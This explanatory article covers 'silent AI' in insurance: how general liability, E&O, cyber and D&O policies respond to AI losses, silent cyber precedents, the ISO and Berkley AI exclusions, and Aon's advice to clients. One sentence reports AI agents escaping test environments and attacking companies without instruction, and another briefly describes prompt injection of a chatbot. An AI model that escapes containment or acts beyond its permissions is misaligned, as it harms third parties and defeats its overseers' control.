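# Silent AI exposures, AI exclusions in insurance policies, and Aon's advice to clients

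## What silent AI means and why it is compared with silent cyber

In insurance, "silent AI" means losses caused by artificial intelligence that a policy neither expressly covers nor excludes. Most companies that use AI have this exposure. Lior and Madhok (2025) write in *Insuring the AI age*, for the broker WTW, that ordinary policies may well pay for an AI incident even if they never mention AI. By January 2026 the American insurer W.R. Berkley and the forms bureau Verisk ISO had issued wordings that exclude such losses, and brokers, including Aon, had to tell clients how this affected their cover.

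The insurer on a business policy, which Americans often call the carrier, collects the premium and takes on the risk. It usually passes part of that risk to a reinsurer, a company such as Munich Re or Swiss Re that insures insurers. A broker works for the buyer. Aon, one of the world's largest brokers, advises companies on their risks and places their policies with insurers. It also arranges reinsurance for insurers, so its clients include both the companies that buy insurance and the insurers that sell it.

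The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms on which most American insurers base their general liability policies, as Lyons explains in *Arising Out of AI?* (2026). Insurers generally submit new wordings to the insurance regulator of each state where they plan to use them. This submission, called a filing, allows the insurer to use the wording but does not require it to, according to several market sources in Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026).

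### How a liability policy works

In June 2024, the City of Kirkland, Washington, bought its neighborhood associations a year of liability insurance for $4,153. The policy documents, AmGUARD Insurance Company's *Common Policy Declarations* (2024), include ISO's commercial general liability (CGL) form, the basic liability policy for American businesses.

Under Coverage A of the form, the insurer promises to pay any compensation that the insured legally owes for bodily injury or property damage, and to defend the insured against lawsuits over them. The harm must come from an "occurrence", meaning an accident. Property damage means physical injury to tangible property or the loss of its use, and electronic data does not count as tangible. Coverage B provides the same protection for "personal and advertising injury", which is a closed list of offenses: false arrest, malicious prosecution, wrongful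 eviction, libel, slander and disparagement, invasion of privacy, and a few kinds of copying in advertisements.

The exclusions come next, and they remove coverage for war, pollution, injury that the insured intended, and so on. Endorsements are pages added to the standard form to widen, narrow or clarify it for a particular buyer. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Commercial General Liability Endorsements* (2003), a general liability endorsement whose number begins with 21 is an exclusion. Kirkland's policy has many exclusion endorsements, some from ISO and some the insurer's own, for asbestos, lead, fungus, radioactive matter and other things, but none of them mentions AI.

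The policy can still cover AI losses despite that omission. Coverage A depends on the kind of harm and whether it was accidental, and the form does not list permitted causes. In Lior and Madhok's example, a visitor injured by an AI-driven robot has suffered a bodily injury, so the insurer must pay unless it can point to an exclusion. In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, restated the state's rules for coverage disputes, and courts elsewhere in the country follow broadly similar ones. The policyholder must show that the claim falls within the policy's basic promise, and the insurer must then prove that an exclusion applies. Judges read exclusions narrowly and interpret truly ambiguous wording in favor of cover.

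Definitions of silent AI differ. Kennedys' *Silent AI* (2025), from the law firm, defines it as unintended cover, which assumes that the insurer ends up paying. The legal blog Regulation Tomorrow uses the term for risks that a policy neither explicitly covers nor excludes, which leaves the outcome open. The wider definition is more useful because a policy that doesn't mention AI can still clearly settle a claim, sometimes against the policyholder.

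### One chatbot and four policies

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already traveled could still claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy, posted on another page of the site, did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund. Moffatt took the matter to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, and won. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for the chatbot's information, which the tribunal member called "a remarkable submission". Moffatt had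 paid C$1,630.36 instead of the discounted C$979.48, so the tribunal awarded the difference of C$650.88, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

An airline would not make an insurance claim over C$812, and insurance plays no part in the decision. But suppose 10,000 passengers had received the same answer and lost the same amount. The damages would come to about C$6.5 million, and the airline would check whether its insurance covered them. Suppose also that its policies are American-style and have no AI wording.

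The CGL insurer would refuse to cover these claims, and under the standard form it would be right. The passengers lost money, but nobody suffered a bodily injury, no tangible property was damaged, and misquoting a fare is not on the Coverage B list. The insurer would not have to defend the airline either, because that duty extends only to suits seeking the kinds of damages the form covers. Lior and Madhok say more generally that AI-driven advice that causes only financial harm belongs under errors and omissions insurance. An AI exclusion added to this CGL policy would therefore not reduce the airline's coverage for these claims. It could remove a good deal of coverage if the chatbot had told passengers that a rival's aircraft were unsafe, because disparagement is on the Coverage B list.

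Errors and omissions insurance (E&O, or professional indemnity in Britain) is the best fit for the claims. It covers financial loss that a business causes others through faulty professional work or services, and negligent misrepresentation is that sort of fault. Whether the airline would collect depends on how its policy defines the insured services. A definition written for consulting or software might not cover ticket sales. The insurer might also argue that the airline was only returning part of a price it should not have charged. Lior and Madhok add that professional indemnity cover assumes human oversight, and that it is unclear how it would apply to an AI system acting alone.

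A cyber policy probably would not cover the Air Canada chatbot's error. Regulation Tomorrow describes cyber insurance as designed mainly for data breaches, network interruptions and privacy claims that follow unauthorized access or system failure. Nobody had broken into Air Canada's systems, and the chatbot was running normally when it gave its wrong answer. Coverage would be more arguable if an outsider had planted hidden instructions that made the chatbot misquote fares, a technique called prompt injection. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives "unauthorized access to a Computer System" as an example of contested wording, because it is unclear whether the phrase includes prompt injection.

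Directors and officers insurance (D&O) covers claims against a company's leaders over how they ran it or what they disclosed. The passengers' claims would not be against the directors, so the policy would not cover them. But if the refunds hurt the share price and investors sued the directors for putting an unchecked chatbot in front of customers, or for overselling it, the D&O insurer could face a claim. Kennedys date the first American class action over "AI-washing", the overselling of a company's use of AI, to early 2024.

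The CGL policy fairly clearly would not cover the chatbot's mistake, E&O would cover it, with some qualifications, cyber probably would not, and D&O coverage would depend on who sues. All four policies are silent about AI, but that leaves real doubt about coverage under only some of them. Insurance Insider points out that the tribunal's ruling binds no other court, but its analysis finds that early rulings have tended to hold a business responsible when it has presented an AI tool's output as its own. Munich Re's *Mind the Gap* likewise interprets the trend as making AI's users, as well as its makers, responsible for its mistakes. If that holds, silent AI affects the policies of ordinary companies, not only those of a few AI developers.

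### Silent cyber

Insurers had met a gap like this before. In 2018 the broker Willis Towers Watson (now WTW) described silent cyber as potential cyber losses under policies "not specifically designed to cover cyber risk" (quoted in Boyce, 2019, *Lloyd's Moves to Address Silent Cyber Risk*). The gap arose in the same way as in the Kirkland policy. A property policy that covers fire will usually pay whether bad wiring or a hacker started the fire, unless an exclusion applies, but the people who set the premiums had been considering causes like wiring, not hacking. Liability insurers closed part of the gap fairly early. By the 2013 edition, which Kirkland's policy used, ISO's CGL form excluded most damages for lost or corrupted data.

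On June 27, 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread around the world from a hijacked update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies used to file taxes in Ukraine. It infected about 10,000 machines at the drugmaker Merck within ninety seconds and more than 40,000 in the end, according to the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, and it reached at least 64 countries. Merck sought coverage from its property insurers. It held 26 "all risks" policies, which cover any physical loss they do not exclude, with total limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible.

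Cybersecurity Dive put Merck's whole claim at $1.4 billion. Most of the insurers settled along the way, and by the time of the appeal eight were still disputing $699,475,000, a little under 40 percent of the total cover. They relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government, since their consultants had traced the attack to people working for Russia. A trial judge ruled for Merck in December 2021. The appeal court agreed in May 2023, holding that the exclusion required military action and did not apply to malware in accounting software sold to civilian customers. New Jersey's highest court took the case, but the parties settled just before the argument, on terms that Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) reported to be confidential. The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American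 Insurance Company* (2024) dismissed the appeals by agreement, without ruling on the exclusion.

Merck is the standard illustration of silent cyber, though a slightly awkward one, because its policies expressly counted the corruption of data and software as physical damage and covered interruptions caused by a malicious attack on its equipment. The dispute was over an old war exclusion written without hackers in mind. The trial judge wrote that the insurers knew cyberattacks were becoming more common and "did nothing to change the language" of the exclusion, so Merck could fairly assume that it meant traditional warfare. That reasoning could also apply to AI, since an insurer that sees a new risk coming and leaves its wording alone may have trouble arguing later that it never meant to cover that risk.

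Lloyd's of London, the marketplace where groups of underwriters called syndicates insure large and unusual risks, acted without waiting for the courts. The British insurance supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, had asked insurers in January 2019 for plans to reduce their unintended cyber exposure. In Market Bulletin Y5258, dated July 4 of that year, Lloyd's (2019) required all policies to make clear whether they cover losses from a cyber event, "by either excluding or providing affirmative coverage". Underwriters had to fix any "non-affirmative" policy, meaning one that neither excluded nor expressly covered these losses. The rule applied first to policies for damage to the policyholder's own property, from January 1, 2020. Liability insurance and treaty reinsurance (which covers whole portfolios of policies at once) were to follow in two phases during 2020 and 2021. Where local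 law prohibited changing the wording, Lloyd's told underwriters to assume in their own risk calculations that they were covering cyber losses.

The bulletin did not favor exclusion over cover, so underwriters could comply by explicitly doing either. That November, the Lloyd's Market Association, the trade body for Lloyd's underwriters, published model clauses of both kinds in *Property and Marine Cyber Clauses* (2019). The rewording took several years across the various lines of business. In practice, much of the risk moved to a separate cyber market, which Insurance Insider now puts at more than $15 billion in annual premiums worldwide.

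### Carrying the idea over to AI

People in insurance described the problem of silent AI before they had settled on a name for it. In December 2023 Peter Hedberg, a cyber underwriter at Corvus Insurance, told S&P Global (2023) that "we're definitely insuring the effects of AI now", when the industry had not yet introduced any exclusions for generative AI. Two months later Reinsurance News reported a warning from Munich Re that AI exposures in traditional policies could be a major unexpected risk, since insurers might not have considered them when setting prices. The term itself appears in Swiss Re's *AI*, part of the reinsurer's 2024 survey of emerging risks, which urged insurers to find out what their policies already covered "silently". A white paper from Macquarie University and the consultancy Privcore used the phrase "silent AI risks" the same year, again by analogy with cyber. It is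 unclear who coined the term, and anyone who knew the phrase "silent cyber" could have arrived at it independently.

The comparison with silent cyber describes a current problem and predicts how insurers will deal with it. Insurers are carrying AI losses they never priced, because their policies don't mention AI. The prediction is that they will exclude those losses or affirm cover for them, and that specialist policies will develop to cover what ordinary ones exclude. Lior and Madhok place AI where cyber was when insurers began to tighten their terms, and Lyons sees the same pattern moving faster. The description is hard to dispute, at least for injury, property damage and the Coverage B offenses, where a policy like Kirkland's would apply to an AI loss as to any other. The prediction is less certain, because it assumes that insurers can separate AI from everything else a business does.

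Bill Pieroni of the software company DXC doubts that they can. Silent cyber was the easier problem, Pieroni told Insurance Insider, because "you could wall that off". A ransomware attack or a data breach is an event with a date, whereas an AI system's output becomes part of the company's own conduct, in the advice it gives or the people it hires. There is something to this, though the wall around cyber was never as tidy as Pieroni suggests. The Lloyd's definition of cyber risk took in accidental acts and omissions as well as attacks. (Whether AI losses could also strike many policyholders at once, as NotPetya did, is a separate dispute.)

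Leung and colleagues distinguish silent AI from silent cyber by the question a claims handler has to ask. For silent cyber, it was usually whether an otherwise ordinary loss involved a cyber event. With AI, the handler may have to decide whether the system caused the loss, was a tool used to cause it, was itself the product that failed, or was only part of the background. Air Canada's case was simple in this respect because the chatbot answered the customer directly. If an employee had asked a chatbot for the refund rule, edited its answer and emailed it to the passenger, Moffatt, the loss would have been the same, but it would be much less clear whether AI had caused it.

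## The case for excluding AI, and the wordings that do it

Insurers set premiums by estimating, mostly from past claims, how often clients will suffer losses and how much each loss will cost. AI has produced few claims so far. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, spoke in October 2026 of "very limited claim activity to date", according to Saini's *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (2026). Lawsuits are more common, and Insurance Journal cites a study by Gallagher, another broker, in which AI-related suits rose 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. But about 23 percent of those suits were patent and copyright cases, and a CGL policy covers very little patent or copyright liability. An underwriter could not use these figures to work out what to charge for covering injuries caused by chatbots.

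Insurers also complain that they cannot see how the systems work. PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks* quotes Dennis Bertram, head of European cyber insurance at Mosaic, calling the output of AI models "too much of a black box". Mosaic insures some software that contains AI but has refused to cover large language models such as those behind ChatGPT. Saini adds a more recent worry, that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their AI agents escaped test environments and attacked companies without instruction. Opacity alone would probably not stop an insurer, though. Malpractice insurers cannot observe a surgeon's thinking either, but they have decades of claims to go by.

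### Accumulation

Insurers' most serious reason for excluding AI is accumulation, where one cause produces many insured losses at once. NotPetya did this after spreading from one hijacked software update. AI could cause similar losses if thousands of businesses run their chatbots on the same model.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, and each has a 1 percent chance every year of an AI loss costing $1 million. The insurer should expect 100 losses a year, or $100 million. If the losses are independent, so that one client's loss makes another's no more likely, the yearly total will stay near that figure. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far results stray from the average, is the square root of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 10 losses ($10 million). Leaving expenses aside, an insurer that collects $120 million in premiums will lose money in roughly one year out of fifty, and the shortfall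 will usually be small.

Now suppose that all 10,000 clients use the same model, and that the 1 percent is the chance of the model failing for everyone at once. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other. Ten years of premiums would total $1.2 billion, and the chance of a failure within those ten years is nearly 10 percent. A slightly higher premium would not solve the problem, because the insurer would have to keep billions of dollars in capital or reinsurance ready every year to support a business that earns $120 million.

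Real portfolios fall in between, because companies use different models for different jobs and an error rarely costs all of them the same amount. Even a small shared risk makes the total cost much harder to predict. If one-tenth of each client's risk comes from a common failure and the rest is independent, the expected cost stays at $100 million but the standard deviation rises from about $10 million to more than $300 million. Nobody knows what the real fraction is. Doyle said that Marsh was still trying to understand how AI risks aggregate, and Kevin Kalinich of Aon has warned of thousands of correlated claims from one AI provider's error, as The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports.

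Lyons gives a different example, in which a badly calibrated AI vision system passes a whole defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of a claim over one faulty unit. The losses accumulate within one client's policy, whose limit caps what the insurer pays. Such limits protect the insurer much less when the same failure hits 10,000 policies.

Accumulation is a strong argument for excluding shared failures, but a weaker one for excluding an injury caused by a mistake peculiar to one company's chatbot, which is as independent of other claims as a fall on a wet floor. Chubb, a large insurer, made this distinction when it agreed to cover certain AI incidents but excluded events that could cause "widespread" ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*.

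Joseph Lam, a vice president at Verisk who helped write its AI exclusions, argues that they benefit buyers too. Without exclusions, Lam told Insurance Journal in July 2026, underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". A shop that accepts an AI exclusion would at least keep its insurance for customers' falls and faulty goods. Lam's employer supplies the forms, and he named no business that had lost its insurance for lack of an exclusion. But *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, from the law firm Fenwick, cites market reports of insurers declining AI exposures entirely. Competition may limit how far insurers go in either direction. Alana McMullin, a partner at the law firm Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal that aggressive exclusions could make a policy harder to sell, and that some insurers might cover AI for an extra premium instead.

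### ISO's three endorsements

Insurers asked Verisk for a way to exclude generative AI, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Verisk announced three optional endorsements in July 2025, for use from January 2026. The specimen of one, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), fits on a single page.

PropertyCasualty360 reproduces the wording of all three endorsements. CG 40 47 amends both halves of the CGL policy to exclude bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 amends only Coverage B, which insures personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI from the separate products and completed operations coverage, which insures harm from a company's goods and finished work.

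All three define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that has "the ability to create content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video and code. Verisk told Independent Agent that it based the definition on definitions from government sources and the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators.

Independent Agent distinguishes generative AI, which creates new content, from other AI, which processes data and makes decisions. By that distinction, the vision system in Lyons's example, one of the clearest illustrations of the insurers' problem, is not generative, so ISO's standard exclusion would leave the insurer paying for the defective production run. The insurer might reply that the word "responses" in the exclusion covers a verdict of "pass" on each unit.

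A hypothetical case shows what each form does. A furniture seller's chatbot writes an advertisement and an assembly guide. The advertisement falsely claims that a rival's bunk beds collapse. The guide leaves out a bolt, and a customer is injured when their bunk bed collapses. Both the rival and the customer sue.

If the seller has an ordinary CGL policy with no AI endorsement, its insurer should defend both suits, the rival's under Coverage B and the customer's under Coverage A. The insurer could refuse both if CG 40 47 were attached, but only the rival's if CG 40 48 were attached instead. CG 35 08 would not affect the CGL policy, because it amends a different coverage part. If the seller had bought that part separately, the insurer could use CG 35 08 to refuse the customer's claim, since ISO's standard wording treats instructions as part of the product. That part does not insure the rival's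 claim, with or without the endorsement. If an employee had written the same advertisement and guide without AI, none of the three endorsements would apply.

PropertyCasualty360 explains that ISO's general liability program never contemplated generative AI and that the exclusions clarify this intent, but it also says that attaching any of them will generally reduce coverage. Policyholders' lawyers are likely to prefer the second statement. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, from Policyholder Pulse, a legal blog for insurance buyers, points out that courts sometimes treat a new exclusion as evidence that earlier policies covered the risk. Earlier policies still matter because many CGL policies cover injuries that occur during the policy year, even if the lawsuit comes later. A company sued in 2026 over an injury in 2023 would turn to its 2023 policy, which almost certainly has no AI exclusion.

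### Berkley's absolute exclusion

W.R. Berkley's "Artificial Intelligence Exclusion (Absolute)" (form PC 51380) goes much further. Its edition date is June 2024, a year before Verisk announced the ISO endorsements. Lawyers began to discuss it widely in 2025, after the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth published the text in *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* in National Law Review.

The form defines artificial intelligence as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Most of this follows the definition that the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 2023 as a basis for AI policy. Policy needs a wide definition, but in an insurance exclusion the same wording could apply to a spam filter, a credit-scoring system or software that plans delivery routes, none of which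 has to generate text or pictures. Policyholder Pulse notes that, read literally, it could include kinds of machine assistance that companies have used for years.

The exclusion removes coverage for claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the use, development or deployment of AI "by any person or entity", so the AI doesn't have to belong to the policyholder. It applies to a company's failure to notice that somebody else's content came from AI, and to any product or service that incorporates AI. It expressly includes promises that a chatbot or virtual customer service agent makes. If an airline's E&O policy had this endorsement, the insurer could use that clause to refuse claims like the Air Canada passenger's, even though E&O is otherwise the best fit for them.

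Other clauses exclude claims arising from breaches of AI regulations, official demands that a company investigate AI risks, and the company's own statements about AI. If the furniture seller falsely told investors that its chatbot had halved its costs, and they sued, Berkley's form would exclude the claim even though the chatbot hadn't malfunctioned. The form might even affect a seller that uses no AI, because the excluded statements include a company's assessment of the threat that AI poses to its business, for instance from competitors.

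Lawyers disagree about which policies the form amends. Hunton, Policyholder Pulse and Insurance Journal list D&O, E&O and fiduciary liability, which covers the people who run employee benefit plans. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026) mentions only D&O and E&O. Lathrop GPM, describing absolute AI exclusions in general, lists D&O and fiduciary policies, as well as employment practices policies, which cover claims such as discrimination. None of them lists general liability. The body of the form refers only to "this Coverage Part", so a buyer has to check the heading of the endorsement in its own policy.

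Berkley's form would probably not affect the furniture seller's coverage for the customer's injury claim, because D&O and E&O policies usually exclude bodily injury and the claim belongs under the CGL policy. The seller could lose coverage for the rival's claim over the advertisement if it was relying on an E&O policy that covered disparagement, because the form excludes content created with AI. Coverage B of the CGL policy could also apply to that claim, so excluding it from both policies would take a Berkley-style exclusion on the E&O policy and either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 on the CGL policy.

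Some insurers have chosen wording between these two. Hamilton Insurance Group has excluded claims "in any way involving" generative AI, according to Policyholder Pulse, and its definition names ChatGPT, Bard, Midjourney and DALL-E as examples. The definition is narrower than Berkley's, but the phrase that connects AI to the claim is at least as wide. (Google had renamed Bard by early 2024, so the list was quick to date.)

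### The report of November 2025

On November 23, 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies. In its Illinois filing, AIG called generative AI a "wide-ranging technology" and predicted that events leading to claims would "likely increase over time", according to PYMNTS's summary of the report. But AIG told the newspaper that it "has no plans to implement" the exclusions "at this time".

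The two statements are compatible because an insurer can file wording without using it straight away. *Old Policies for New Technology*, by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that insurers often file broader language than they immediately intend to use, so that they can introduce it at a later renewal. A client of such an insurer is covered for now but could lose that cover at short notice.

News accounts of the filings cited several expensive or embarrassing AI incidents. In the largest, the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google for at least $110 million after Google's AI Overview, the summary above search results, wrongly stated that a state attorney general was suing Wolf River. The Decoder also mentions the Air Canada case, and Tom's Hardware describes how the engineering firm Arup lost £20 million after fraudsters used a digital clone of an executive to deceive its staff.

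Only Wolf River's claim is the kind a standard CGL policy would normally cover. It alleges defamation, which is on the Coverage B list, whereas Air Canada's passenger lost money through bad advice and Arup was itself the victim of a theft. But Wolf River's case is an imperfect guide to what ordinary businesses face, because the $110 million is the company's demand rather than a court award, and few companies publish AI-written statements to as many people as Google does.

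There is a real risk, however, that courts will hold companies responsible for what their AI writes. In June 2026 Google said it would appeal a German ruling that made it liable for false claims in AI Overviews (Foo, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026). A month later, a ruling allowed the American activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google to continue (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). That ruling did no more than let the case proceed, but it matters to insurers because a case that survives an early challenge costs more to defend.

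### The objection to "arising out of"

Policyholders' lawyers object most to the words that connect the loss to AI. An exclusion for losses "arising out of" AI can apply even when AI was far from the main cause. Lathrop GPM warns that even incidental use of an AI tool may trigger the exclusion, and that using another company's tool may not prevent this.

*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) gives a workplace safety example from a white paper by the law firm Reed Smith and Haven Safety AI, which sells AI-assisted accident investigations. (The headline refers to regulatory records, not a count of policies.) Suppose a factory uses AI to summarize the report on a minor accident, and the summary omits a loose machine guard. A manager reads the summary and does nothing, and a month later the machine injures a visiting contractor. The loose guard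 caused the injury, and the manager might have missed it in the full report too. But the AI's output contributed, so the insurer could try to deny the claim under CG 40 47.

Nick Studer, who heads Marsh's risk business, made a similar point about AI that merely changes an existing risk, saying it will be "impossible to unbundle" from the chain of causes, according to Saini. Policyholder Pulse argues that if a company uses AI in marketing, customer service, logistics and hiring, nearly every claim against it will have some connection with AI, and an exclusion that applied to all of them would leave the policy almost worthless. American courts often refuse to read an exclusion so widely that it would "swallow" the coverage the customer bought.

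Courts can also limit an exclusion in less drastic ways. Insurers must generally defend a whole lawsuit if any part of it might be covered. If the furniture seller's injured customer blames weak timber as well as the missing bolt, the insurer may have to defend the whole case despite CG 40 47. Jones Day advises buyers to avoid this argument by negotiating beforehand. They can ask the insurer to delete "arising out of", or to add an exception for incidental use, bodily injury or ordinary negligence.

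Insurers can reply that the phrase is ordinary insurance language. ISO used it in the same round of filings for its new exclusions on assault and human trafficking, as the wordings in PropertyCasualty360 show. A stricter test, such as requiring AI to be the main cause, would create its own disputes about how much the guard, the manager or the summary contributed to the factory injury. It would also leave the insurer covering some AI losses that it could not price. Darryl Smith, a partner at the law firm Clyde & Co, considers the ISO endorsements an important step in helping insurers define, price and manage AI risks, according to Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*. The endorsements are also optional, so an insurer can choose the narrower CG 40 48 for a client whose main AI risk is its advertising.

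This reply is reasonable about the phrase, but the comparison with assault is weak. Most claims against a furniture seller don't involve assault, so that exclusion leaves most of the coverage in place. AI may soon have some part in most of what the seller writes, orders and delivers. The same three words therefore remove far more coverage when "generative artificial intelligence" follows them, and they will remove more each year as companies adopt it, even if nobody changes the wording.

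How broadly the AI exclusions apply depends on the courts. In July 2026 McMullin told Insurance Journal that there was not yet a leading case on how to interpret them, and expected the first disputes to involve E&O and D&O policies.

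## Aon's position and its advice on coverage gaps

Aon was discussing AI exclusions with clients about five months before Verisk announced its endorsements. It held a panel in Chicago on February 26, 2025, and later reported that some insurers had begun to exclude AI, while eight offered AI-specific insurance or endorsements. It also listed ten kinds of ordinary policy, including general liability, crime and product recall, that "may partially respond" to AI claims.

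### The Senate testimony

Kevin Kalinich, who leads Aon's work on intangible assets such as data and software, told a US Senate subcommittee on July 30, 2025 that some insurers were adding AI exclusions or sublimits to ordinary policies (*Testimony of Kevin Kalinich*, 2025). A sublimit caps the payment for one kind of loss below the policy's overall limit. He said some E&O policies excluded claims over decisions that algorithms made "solely or materially". Cyber policies might exclude the unauthorized use of training data unless the company could show explicit consent. Media liability policies, which cover claims such as libel, were starting to restrict cover for content produced entirely by generative models.

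The E&O exclusion would clearly apply to a chatbot like Air Canada's, which answered the passenger without an employee's involvement. If an employee had relied on an AI summary, the insurer and the policyholder would have to argue over whether the summary was "material". The media restriction is narrower because it covers only content that is entirely the model's work. The furniture seller's advertisement would not meet that condition if an employee had rewritten half of it, though ISO's "arising out of" wording might still exclude the claim.

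Kalinich blamed these restrictions on a shortage of data. Insurers can price many AI risks using data on older risks, such as cyberattacks and employment disputes. But they have too little data to price deepfakes under crime policies, hallucinations (false statements that an AI system presents as fact) under E&O policies, or faults in autonomous robots under general and product liability policies.

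His remedy was Bayesian modeling, in which an insurer starts with an estimate and revises it as claims come in. Suppose an insurer assumes that 1 percent of its clients will have an AI loss each year, and gives that assumption as much weight as a year's experience with 1,000 clients. It then insures 1,000 clients for a year, and 30 have losses. The revised estimate is 40 losses among 2,000 clients, or 2 percent. If the insurer had given its assumption five times the weight, the estimate would be 80 among 6,000, or 1.3 percent. The method lets insurers set a price sooner, but while claims are few, the price depends heavily on the starting estimate.

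Kalinich told the senators that insurers and brokers were also writing new endorsements to fill the gaps. Insurers typically charged extra for them and wanted evidence of controls, such as audit trails, checks for bias and tests of the model's output. Companies with strong controls got broader terms, which Kalinich called a "virtuous cycle". Similarly, a building with sprinklers usually costs less to insure against fire. But fire insurers know from claims roughly how much sprinklers save them, and Kalinich gave no comparable figure for an AI audit.

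From lawmakers, he wanted clarity about who is liable when AI causes harm. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel or making payments with little supervision, blur responsibility between the developer, the company using the agent and the person who gave it instructions. Kalinich asked for a national framework of principles, along with model state laws or "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can try out new kinds of insurance under a regulator's supervision. He held up the SAFETY Act of 2002, which protects makers of antiterrorism technology from some lawsuits, as a good example of government encouraging a new technology. (Aon had advised the government on the insurance side of that law.)

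He did not ask Congress to restrict AI exclusions or to make insurers offer cover. A SAFETY Act for AI might not help most of Aon's clients much either. If it protected developers from lawsuits, injured people would have more reason to sue deployers, the businesses that use AI systems made by others.

### One large loss or a thousand linked ones

According to Tom's Hardware, Kalinich told the *Financial Times* for its November 2025 report on the insurers' filings that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from an AI agent that misfired at one company. The Decoder reported him as saying that the industry could not handle 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims caused by one AI provider's error.

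If 1,000 linked losses cost $400 million each, the total would be $400 billion. The September 11 attacks cost insurers more than $40 billion, and insurers restricted terrorism cover until governments agreed to back it, as Rosanes recounts in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Kalinich presumably did not mean that every linked claim would reach $400 million, but even 1,000 claims of $40 million each would roughly match the September 11 losses.

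Good governance reduces linked losses much less than ordinary ones. In the earlier example, 10,000 clients share one-tenth of their risk. If every client improves its controls and halves the part of the risk that is its own, the expected cost falls from $100 million a year to $55 million, but the standard deviation stays above $300 million because almost all of it comes from the shared failure. The insurer could cut its premiums, but it would still need nearly as much capital in reserve. The virtuous cycle is therefore a good reason to cover a careful company's own mistakes, but it does little to solve the accumulation problem. A client can reduce its shared risk by keeping a second provider's model ready, though that helps only if the two models don't fail together.

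### What Aon told clients in 2026

Aon's *AI Risk 2026*, a guide for business leaders, was probably published in the first seven months of 2026. It is undated, but it cites a 2026 report by the security company Netskope, and TechInformed called it "recently published" in an article written before August 2026.

According to Aon's guide, insurers are "not responding with broad exclusions or sharp retrenchment", cover remains available, and underwriters are asking more questions. Aon describes three approaches. Some insurers are drafting AI endorsements that they can attach case by case, especially where a risk is severe or poorly understood. Others add express, or affirmative, cover for AI losses to existing cyber, E&O, media and employment practices policies. A few sell standalone AI policies, which Aon considers clear in scope but narrow and limited in the amount of cover they offer.

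Aon sees advantages in adding affirmative cover to an existing policy. Insurers have more capital behind established kinds of insurance than behind new AI products. Using an existing policy also avoids "other insurance" disputes, in which two policies might both cover a loss and each insurer says the other should pay first.

The guide also warns that some endorsements look like clarifications but "introduce silent limitations that narrow what was previously covered". Suppose an airline's E&O policy insures "customer information services" and does not mention AI. At renewal, the insurer offers an endorsement confirming that these services include "answers prepared with AI tools and reviewed by an employee". The endorsement appears to cover the airline's use of AI, but the airline has a chatbot whose answers nobody reviews before customers see them. The airline could reasonably have argued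 that the old wording covered a wrong answer about refunds, but the insurer can now reply that the parties agreed to cover only reviewed answers.

A sublimit can have the same effect. The insurer QBE introduced an endorsement that covers fines under the EU's AI Act up to 2.5 percent of the policy limit, according to Tom's Hardware. On a policy with a $10 million limit, that is $250,000. A company whose policy did not cover such fines gains cover. But if the old policy already covered regulatory fines up to the full limit, without specifying which regulations, the endorsement could reduce the company's cover for AI Act fines by up to $9.75 million. A buyer has to compare the endorsement with the earlier policy to tell whether it adds or removes cover.

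### Reviewing the policies

Taken together, Aon's statements since February 2025 amount to a review in five steps, and policyholders' lawyers add detail on the negotiation.

A company starts by listing where it uses AI. The list should include AI inside software bought from others, the ways criminals could use AI against the company, and tools that employees use without permission, which Aon calls "shadow AI". According to TechInformed, Netskope found that 47 percent of people who use generative AI at work still do so through personal apps, down from 78 percent a year earlier.

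The next step is to match each AI use to the claim it could cause and the policy that would cover it. The 2026 guide says that companies are reviewing their cyber, E&O, employment practices, crime and D&O policies. That list omits general liability, the policy that ISO's endorsements amend, so a company that reviewed only the listed policies could miss the most widely available AI exclusion. It also helps to read the policies side by side. Fenwick warns of "gap risk", where insurers narrow each policy independently until no single policy fully covers AI losses.

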